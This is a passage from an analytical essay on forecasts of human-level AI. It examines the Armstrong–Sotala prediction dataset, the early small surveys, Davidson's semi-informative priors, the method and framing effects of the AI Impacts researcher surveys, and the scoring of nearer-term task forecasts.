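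Muehlhauser estimated by eye, from a cleaned-up version of the same data together with the surveys, that the median forecast had moved about one year later with each calendar year. His less cynical explanation is that when people have no idea how long something will take, ten years feels like the soonest they can reasonably say, and more than fifty feels overconfident unless they have a specific obstacle in mind. His own 70% interval in 2015 was 10 to 120 years, and he said that if he forgot his answer and were asked again, he might well say 15 to 90.

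Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at any. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI get neither advantage. Work that needs new insights is also harder to forecast than what Armstrong and Sotala called "grind". Managers can often estimate how long familiar work will take, but mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. In AI nobody even knows which insights are missing. Armstrong and Sotala complained that forecasts based on the falling price of computing treat the whole problem as grind, often without giving a reason. They made an exception for whole-brain emulation, where they found the case for grind convincing.

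### The misread column

The claim about experts lasted until *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. One column gave the method behind each prediction, and "expert authority" was one of its eight possible entries. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, matching the number of "experts" in the paper, and the other 33 matched the number of "non-experts". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

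"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave a date without explaining it and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An expert who gave a reason, such as a trend in hardware, went into the other group, so Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others appeared in both. Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed Minsky quotation in *Life*, counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of general AI, did not.

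Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, although about thirty more were doubtful for other reasons. The labels overlapped a good deal with real expertise, so the original claim might still have been true, but the paper was no longer much evidence for it. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
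|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People who were trying to build general intelligence predicted about twice as often as other AI researchers that it would arrive soon. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought every group except "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years. The data therefore offer some support for a cluster around twenty years, but not much for the idea that all groups think alike. A difference between the groups would not show that experts are more accurate, since nobody yet knew the right date.

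### Do people predict it within their own lifetimes?

In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates tended to fall around when each colleague would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, later generalized this into a law that people predict a wonderful technology for the last years in which they could still benefit from it. He called it the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. For human-level AI, the suspected motive is the hope that superhuman machines will save the predictor from dying.

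Armstrong and Sotala estimated the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they had collected. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. A looser version of the law requires only that the date fall within the predictor's lifetime. Sotala tested this version by assuming that everyone lives to 80, and found that 31 dates fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 after it.

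AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test. If people tended to predict that human-level AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older people would predict shorter waits, and age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. In the same dataset the correlation was −0.017, almost zero. The data do not support a general rule, though a few people may still have predicted what they hoped to live to see.

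### Who names a date

Selection bias is a greater concern. As in the early years, researchers who expect a long wait have less reason to publish a date. People also tend to choose a field because they think it will succeed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* offers rough guesses that volunteered predictions give dates less than ten years earlier than survey answers do, and that groups selected for optimism give medians around twenty years earlier than other groups.

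The 95 predictions were also far from independent, and friends who have read the same books often predict similar years. About 70% of the individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, or people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Polls such as Michie's in 1972 include people who would never have volunteered a date. But the bias towards optimism remains if the pollster surveys a conference of enthusiasts, as most pollsters did before 2013.

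### The small surveys

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the original summer study. The organisers had the audience vote, using wireless handsets, on the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 voters, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". The organisers did not publish the results, which later appeared in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

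That is by far the highest share of "never" answers in any of these surveys, and the wording may explain some of it. Someone who counts emotion as an aspect of intelligence could say "never" and still expect machines to do every job. The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought, and only 14% of the 110 who answered said "never".

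Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people for *How long until human-level AI?* (2011) at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers working directly on general intelligence. The respondents' median dates for a machine passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, when some respondents asked which Turing test was meant, the interviewers told them to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in a 2025 experiment, but the games lasted five minutes, so the result does not settle these forecasts.

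The AGI-09 respondents gave a median of 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize, but disagreed about the order of the milestones. They moved their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding, which a typing error had changed to $1 billion for some of them.

At an Oxford conference in January 2011, 35 people answered a similar question about human-level machine intelligence. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported median dates of 2028, 2050 and 2150 for the same three probabilities. According to the announcement of the results, this was a small study of a self-selected group and did not prove anything in particular.

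Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They used their own, less strict definition of HLMI and told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. They invited four groups:

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
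| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 largely reflects who replied. AGI conference-goers supplied 42% of the answers and had a median of 2040, while the other groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Muehlhauser thought the most-cited authors were the only group that had been chosen by an objective standard and was mostly made up of AI scientists without a special interest in HLMI. Only 29 of them answered, and their mean year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2072, with a standard deviation of 110 years.

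All the 10% years in the table have passed. This doesn't show that the respondents were wrong, because someone who gives an event a 10% chance by 2022 thinks it will probably not have happened by then.

Respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year. Two people (1.2%) did so for a 10% chance, seven (4.1%) for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. The last figure is the share who put the chance of HLMI ever existing below 90%, not the share who thought it would never exist. Only the seven who ticked "never" for 50% put that chance below 50%. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, which makes the 90% dates look earlier than they should.

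Another answer is hard to reconcile with these. Asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two people ticked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI. Some may have meant that no single method would be enough, or may not have read the option carefully. The most popular choice was cognitive science, with 47.9%, while 39.6% chose neural networks, on which today's leading systems are based.

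Sceptics may also have been less willing to reply. Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To see whether non-respondents thought differently, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 and got three answers. One, from the philosophy conference, gave a 50% year that was 55 years later than that group's median. The other two, from most-cited authors, were earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers were too few to reliably show such a difference. Later surveys of AI researchers drew on much larger groups.

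### What seventy years without success imply

In the late eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that beforehand every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The answer, known as Laplace's rule of succession, is (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

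Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried the rule on AGI, by which he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, counted each year since the 1956 Dartmouth study as one attempt. After 64 failures, the chance of another is 65 ÷ 66. The chance of sixteen more, up to the end of 2036, is

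65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 0.80

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejected this result because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which nobody should have believed in 1956. He compared it to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about one more month, when we already know that most buildings last far longer. The rule's answer also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last. If each lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

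He solved this by choosing a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1 in X, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is 1 in (X + n). He called the result a "semi-informative prior", a starting estimate that uses common sense and comparable cases but no details of AI research. With X at 300, his preferred value, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4%.

Davidson based the figure of 300 partly on other ambitious technologies that scientists had seriously tried to develop. He listed eleven successes, which had taken a median of 75 years, but thought AGI might be harder. He called all his arguments for the number fairly weak and considered anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. A value of 300 implies an even chance of success within 299 years of starting.

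He also tried measuring effort by researchers' working time or by computing power, both of which he expected to grow quickly. These versions gave 8% and 15% by 2036. After combining several versions and setting aside 10% for AGI being impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

The same method shows how much failure should raise the probability of never. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave a 20% chance to AGI never arriving, and that all seventy years since then count as failures. If AGI is possible, the chance of n failures in a row is (X − 1) ÷ (X + n − 1). For a person who put the first-year chance at 1 in 2, seventy failures had a probability of only 1/71, or 1.4%, if AGI was possible. The probability of never rises to

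0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.014) = 0.95

For a person who put it at 1 in 300, the probability of seventy failures was 299/369, or 81%, and the probability of never rises only to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.81) = 0.24

Other starting points give these results:

| First-year chance, if AGI is possible | Chance of 70 failures, if AGI is possible | Probability of never after 70 failures | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
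|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.4% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 11% | 69% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 50 | 41% | 38% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 59% | 30% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 81% | 24% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 21% | 0.7% |

As with the setbacks up to 1994, failure counts most against people who expected early success. In the last column, someone who began at 1 in 2 and someone who began at 1 in 1,000 both reach a 0.7% chance for the next ten years, because AGI now looks impossible to the first person and the second always expected it to be slow.

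Davidson concluded that past failure is a good reason to doubt very early dates but cannot by itself justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. A lower figure has to come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of building AGI is unrealistic, since nobody could have built it in 1957. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the model, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" with a probability of its own, and called the approach useless. Davidson had tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its yearly chance starts very low, rises and then slowly falls. When he gave this version and the constant version the same chance of success in the first hundred years, their yearly chances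 differed by less than a factor of about two after the first few decades. However, the stepwise version did not include information about how many steps remained, and somebody who knew that could reach a very different answer.

Davidson deliberately left out of his model any evidence about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and how close they might be to AGI, though he acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence. The only evidence that changes the model's estimates is how much effort has gone into the research and whether AGI exists yet. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The drop would be the same whether the best systems of 2025 were hardly better than those of 1956 or just short of human level.

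## The large surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2026

Unlike Davidson's model, surveys of people who publish AI research draw on knowledge of what AI systems can do. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked thousands of these researchers when machines will be able to do all human work. Their median year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, has moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the latest. Their latest median for full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation, was 2098. The two questions seem to mean nearly the same thing, but the median answers are 56 years apart, so the 2042 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how AI Impacts got it.

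### Who answered

Earlier pollsters mostly questioned people attending conferences on human-level AI. Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts surveys, wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI venues, whatever their views on human-level AI. For the 2016 survey, her team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published the previous year at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of recent authors at the same conferences, because another survey was using the other half. In 2023 they invited every recent author they could find and added three more conferences and a journal.

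Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In 2023 they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 1,607 failed. They first tried two pilot groups, each with 5% of the addresses, and offered people in one group $50 each, or the same amount for charity, and those in the other nothing. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so they offered everyone the money. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the survey took about 16 minutes.

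To fit many topics into that time, the survey software gave each person a random selection of the questions, so the group that saw each question should resemble the whole sample. In 2023 Grace and colleagues analysed 1,714 people's answers about HLMI and 774 people's about FAOL.

The fourth survey ran in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed nearly a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

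| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median year for HLMI | Median year for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | 104 or 105 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10%, before removals | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The two figures for 2022 probably differ because of rounding. The combined forecast that year was a wait of 37 years, which Portfolio gives as 2059 and Grace and colleagues as 2060.

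In these surveys, the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, so the predicted wait shortened by about a year each year. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the date moved 13 years earlier. In the older predictions that Muehlhauser examined, by contrast, the forecast date moved about one year later each year.

The new venues do not explain that jump. In 2023 the HLMI date differed by only about three months between people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and people who had published only at the other four venues. In a statistical test on the people who had named years, the change was also too large to attribute to chance.

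On average, though, the same researchers moved their nearer forecasts, for 32 narrower tasks such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, only one year earlier. A distant date can move further than a near one on the same news, but the gap between one year for these tasks and 13 years for HLMI still seems odd, because the tasks are components of HLMI.

### From three answers to one curve

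The median years in the table are not the answer of the middle respondent. AI Impacts calculates them in three steps:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability.
2. A computer fits a gamma curve to each person's three pairs. The curve has two adjustable numbers, which set how far away the rise is and how steep it is. The computer picks the values that make the squared gaps between the curve and the stated probabilities as small as possible.
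3. For each future year, AI Impacts takes the plain average of everyone's curves. The median year is where this average crosses 50%.

Suppose there are only three respondents. Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 4 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Ben's answers for the same probabilities are 20, 50 and 100 years. Chloe says 40 years for 10% and 100 years for 50%, but types "never" for 90%. For all three, the best-fitting gamma curve is close to

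P(within t years) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = 2.67 × t ÷ m

and m is the person's own answer for 50%. For Ben in 20 years' time, x is 2.67 × 20 ÷ 50 = 1.07, which gives 9%, close to the 10% he stated. The three curves and their average look like this:

| Years ahead | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 17% |
| 20 | 90% | 9% | 2% | 34% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% | 15% | 55% |
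| 100 | 100% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average crosses 50% after about 42 years, a date none of them gave. Almost all of the 17% chance in the first ten years comes from Ana.

### What happens to "never"

Chloe said that HLMI would never become 90% likely, but her curve reaches 90% after 200 years and nearly 100% after 500. AI Impacts kept such answers. In 2022 it replaced "never" with the longest wait any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. Grace and colleagues report that the size of this number did not affect the results.

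For someone like Chloe, it can't make much difference. Any gamma curve that passes through her first two answers gets close to 100% within a few centuries. A curve that reached only 90% at 100 million years would badly miss what she said about the next hundred years. The computer therefore matches her first two answers and misses the third by ten percentage points.

The method registers strong doubt but loses moderate doubt. Someone who types "never" for all three probabilities gets a curve that stays near zero for millions of years, which lowers the average in every year anyone is likely to plot. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that HLMI ever arrives can name a year for 50% but not for 90%, and the curve fitted to their answers eventually reaches 100% instead of 70%.

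Half the respondents give probabilities for fixed years and have no place to type "never". One might write 20%, 30% and 30% for the next 10, 20 and 40 years, meaning that HLMI will probably come soon or not at all. The gamma curve fitted to these answers will still rise to 100%.

Very few people typed "never". *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives averages of the unprocessed answers from 2023. The average wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was 457,000 years, a size that suggests each "never" was counted as 100 million years. If so, about four of the roughly 860 people who got the question in this form typed "never", or one in 220. The average for a 50% chance was 1,310 years, which is far too low for even one person to have typed it. For a 90% chance of FAOL, the same arithmetic gives about 1%.

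In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI, a much larger share than gave that answer in the AI Impacts surveys. Müller and Bostrom's definition was easier to meet, which should have produced fewer such answers. However, they printed "never" as an option, while AI Impacts asked for a number of years, so respondents had to think of typing "never" themselves. The respondents were different too, but the gap is so wide that the form of the question probably accounts for much of it. The AI Impacts surveys are therefore a poor guide to how many researchers doubt that HLMI will ever arrive.

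### Naming a year or naming a probability

Asking some people for years and others for probabilities has a large effect on the date, and the effect has gone the same way in 2016, 2022 and 2023. These were the median answers in 2023, before any curve fitting:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| In how many years will it be 10% likely? | 5 | 40 |
| In how many years will it be 50% likely? | 20 | 70 |
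| In how many years will it be 90% likely? | 50 | 100 |
| How likely is it within 10 years? | 10% | 0% |
| How likely is it within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| How likely is it within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL)? | 50% | 10% |

(The mismatch in the last row began as a mistake in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts kept it so that the surveys would stay comparable.)

Respondents who named years typically put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while those who named probabilities typically put it 40 years away. After curve fitting, the estimates were 17 years (roughly 2040) and 34 years (roughly 2057). The published estimate of 2047 combines both groups.

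Grace and colleagues don't explain why this happens. People asked when HLMI will be 90% likely may assume that such a year exists and then look for a reasonable one. People asked about the next ten years can write zero, as at least half did for FAOL. People may also treat the years or probabilities in the question as a hint about the sensible range.

The wording of the question made a 17-year difference to the forecasts, more than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Wording doesn't explain that change, though, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of questions both times. Even the 2023 group that gave the later forecast expected a slightly shorter wait than the combined forecast of 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' expectations have changed than of what date they expect.

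### Every task or every occupation

The second framing effect is much larger. In all four surveys, the median dates for HLMI and FAOL have been between 56 and 105 years apart. The dates should be about the same, because if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupations could not be automated. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ so much, and suggest three possible reasons.

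Respondents may not connect the two ideas as closely as the definitions do. For example, a person can imagine a machine doing each of a nurse's tasks but still find it hard to imagine one working as a nurse.

The questions also differ in that only the HLMI one includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a world war might give a later date for FAOL for that reason. But this can't explain much of the gap. When Adamczewski reran the 2023 answers with AI Impacts' method, HLMI reached 50% in 2047, while FAOL had reached only 20% by 2051. For disruption to explain the difference, respondents would have to think there was about a 60% chance that it would stop progress by then, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Very few people think science is that likely to collapse in less than thirty years.

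The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before they reached FAOL, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. Then they named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they considered "all occupations". People in the HLMI group went straight to "every task", and many of them may have pictured typical tasks instead of the hardest one.

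If that is right, the HLMI answers are too early, because "every" includes the hardest cases whether or not respondents think of them. But a vivid example might instead make people overestimate how long the last occupation will take to automate. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, because AI Impacts has not asked about tasks after making people think of a hard one, or about occupations without the preliminary questions.

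A third way of asking gave an answer close to the one for HLMI. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But each respondent judged only one area, and AI will not reach human level at "every task" until the slowest area does.

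Respondents are also split on full automation of labor (FAOL). For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents' probability curves near 0% and another near 100%, with relatively few in between, so an average of around 50% describes a view that few respondents held.

People who cite the surveys usually leave FAOL out. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and the other 13 gave neither.

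### One set of answers, three dates

Adamczewski also tested how much the published dates depend on the analysis. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points, and about 15% of the fits were extremely poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance by then at 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly. This hardly changed the combined result, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

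Replacing the average with the median made more difference. With the median, the combined chance for each year is the middle respondent's, which in the invented example is always Ben's. The chance within ten years would fall from 17% to 2% because Ana's optimism would no longer raise it, and the chance within a hundred years would rise from 80% to 90% because Chloe's doubts would no longer lower it.

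Finally, Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun gives 2110 as the median year for FAOL, six years before the published 2116.) The FAOL curve is an average, so people who expect FAOL extremely late or never have a strong effect on it and keep it below 80% until 2843.

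AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended his work to readers, but he had only moderate confidence that combining the two questions was an improvement, and very low confidence in preferring the median. Combining the questions makes sense if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, because nobody knows which wording better reflects what researchers believe. But if respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either. A combined date also hides the contradiction between the two sets of answers, which may be the most informative thing in the data.

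He makes a stronger case for showing how far respondents disagree. On his analysis, the middle half of them gave a chance of between 1% and 60% that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. AI Impacts' charts show a narrow band around the curve, which a casual reader could mistake for agreement. The band is a confidence interval for the average, so it narrows as more people answer, however much they disagree.

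### Walsh's survey and the 2019 survey

Other researchers ran large surveys between AI Impacts' first and second. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, wanted a larger and more representative sample than Müller and Bostrom's. He also thought recent successes in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might have brought predicted dates forward. He surveyed experts in AI and robotics as well as people outside the field, and the experts typically predicted HLMI decades later than the non-experts did.

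Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed 524 researchers in late 2019, out of 2,652 invited because they had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that can do "every or almost every task" that people can do now. The word "almost" should make the date earlier, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060, about the same as in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, which limits any comparison.

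They also went back to people who had answered in 2016, which could show whether individuals change their minds. This group's combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it may mean nothing. But it gives no sign that researchers were moving to earlier dates before 2020, and the medians were also stable across 2016, 2019 and 2022. The shift towards earlier dates began after the summer of 2022.

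### Would the people who didn't reply have said something else?

Most people invited to take the surveys did not respond. Critics suspect that researchers with no interest in human-level AI were the least likely to respond, which would leave a sample of people who were enthusiastic or worried about it.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that these response rates are normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, 50% larger than AI Impacts' largest, had a 4% response rate. These comparisons suggest that AI Impacts' response rates aren't unusually low, but they don't show that the 85% or 90% who didn't respond would have agreed with those who did.

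Her other evidence is more useful. AI Impacts did not reveal in the invitation that the survey would ask about catastrophes, and 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so committed enthusiasts can't have made up much of the sample. AI Impacts also looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women, people working in industry and highly cited researchers were under-represented among respondents, but neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on predicted HLMI dates.

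Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply. If people educated in Asia were underrepresented to the same degree, correcting for it would make the overall date about a year earlier. So the one clear bias from who replied makes the published date slightly too late, whereas critics suspect that such bias makes it too early.

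Much of Grace's defence concerns the survey's questions about human extinction, which have drawn most of the criticism. She points out, for example, that the median estimate of that risk is still 5% among people who have hardly thought about the subject. This check has no bearing on the dates that respondents predicted.

She accepts that some bias probably remains. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Twelve answered, and two said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. She suggests learning more by paying some people far more than $50 and checking whether the extra respondents answer differently. If they gave much later dates, that would support the critics.

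### The missing company staff

AI Impacts finds people to survey through their publications, but the companies that build the most advanced systems now publish less in the venues it uses. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers from these companies. In 2023, the proportion of people from industry in general was already only 61% as high among those who replied as among those who did not.

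These researchers know about systems that nobody outside their companies has seen, so their absence is a loss of information. They also have a financial interest in the technology and chose to work where people expect it to succeed, the same selection effect that made AGI conference-goers give earlier dates. Including more of them would probably move the median earlier but would not necessarily make it more accurate.

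### Are AI researchers any good at this?

Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that experts in a subject often forecast it badly. The answers vary so widely that most must be far from the truth, whatever it turns out to be. Grace argues in defence that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly good, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox.

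This works only if the errors are largely independent, so that people who guess too high cancel out people who guess too low. The framing effects show that many of these errors are shared. When a change of wording moves a whole group's answer by 17 years, or by 69, adding more people will not remove the shift. A survey of 2,778 people measures their average answer precisely, but that average still depends on what AI Impacts asked.

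Grace's stronger argument, in the *FAQ*, is that guessing is unavoidable. Any government that decides to speed up or regulate a technology is betting on some view of the future, and a few thousand informed guesses are often better than one official's unstated guess. She also says that people should treat the answers as rough estimates, not highly reliable forecasts. On that reading, the surveys are good evidence that AI researchers do not regard HLMI within a few decades as far-fetched, but poor evidence for any particular year. Some of the survey's nearer forecasts have now come due and allow a more direct test of the respondents' skill.

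### How old the latest answers are

By October 2026 the answers from the fourth survey were 22 months old, and respondents had given them before GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute Turing test in 2025. Even if their predicted dates have not changed, the typical wait for HLMI has shrunk from 18 years to 16.

The researchers may well have changed their minds. The median date moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the 2023 survey, and another five years earlier in the 14 months after it. At either rate, a new survey would give a date in the 2030s or sooner. But two intervals are not enough to establish a trend, and dates that moved earlier on news of rapid progress could move back if progress slowed.

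Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a much smaller, more recent survey of 103 researchers, which the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. The questions concerned AGI, defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Only 3.9% said nobody could ever build it.

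Two thirds of that group therefore expected AGI by about 2031 or thought it was already here, compared with a median of 2042 for HLMI in December 2024. But Cybernews's definition leaves out physical work and does not require the machine to be cheaper than a person, so its respondents should give earlier dates even if researchers' views have not changed. The respondents were also not very consistent. More than half (52.4%) said that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have believed this and also that AGI was already here or no more than five years away.

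## How forecasts of nearer achievements turned out, 2016 to 2026

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet, but researchers answering the AI Impacts surveys also gave dates for smaller achievements, such as folding laundry and writing simple computer code. Some of those dates have passed, as have some from forecasting tournaments, an online survey and company leaders' speeches. Forecasters with no product to sell have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and coding, while people building the technology have often expected it to change jobs and driving sooner than it did.

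### Scoring the 2016 survey

In 2016 AI Impacts asked respondents when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year. Between 24 and 52 people judged each task. Levermore (2023) worked out which tasks AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because a task could be feasible up to a year before AI did it, he compared the results with what respondents had expected for the first five and a half years.

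Levermore graded the forecasts with the Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome). For example, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code for simple jobs, such as sorting a list, within 3 years, and a 50% chance within 10. Levermore rounded down to the last probability whose date had passed, so he counted this as a 10% forecast. He judged that AI could do the task, so the forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, a very bad score. For folding laundry as fast as a shop employee, the median respondent gave a chance of exactly 50% within five and a half years. No robot could do it, so that forecast scores (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, as any 50% forecast does whatever the outcome.

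Across all 32 tasks the average was 0.21. Levermore worried that rounding down was unfair to the respondents, but drawing straight lines between their answers instead gives 0.22. He concluded that they had been "in general pretty accurate", because they would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to come 1.5 times as soon (0.29).

That seems generous. Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks. Someone who knew only that total in 2016 could have given each task a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. The respondents did know something about the order in which AI would do the tasks, however. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31. That shuffle was unlucky, but the average over all possible shuffles, about 0.27, is still worse than 0.21.

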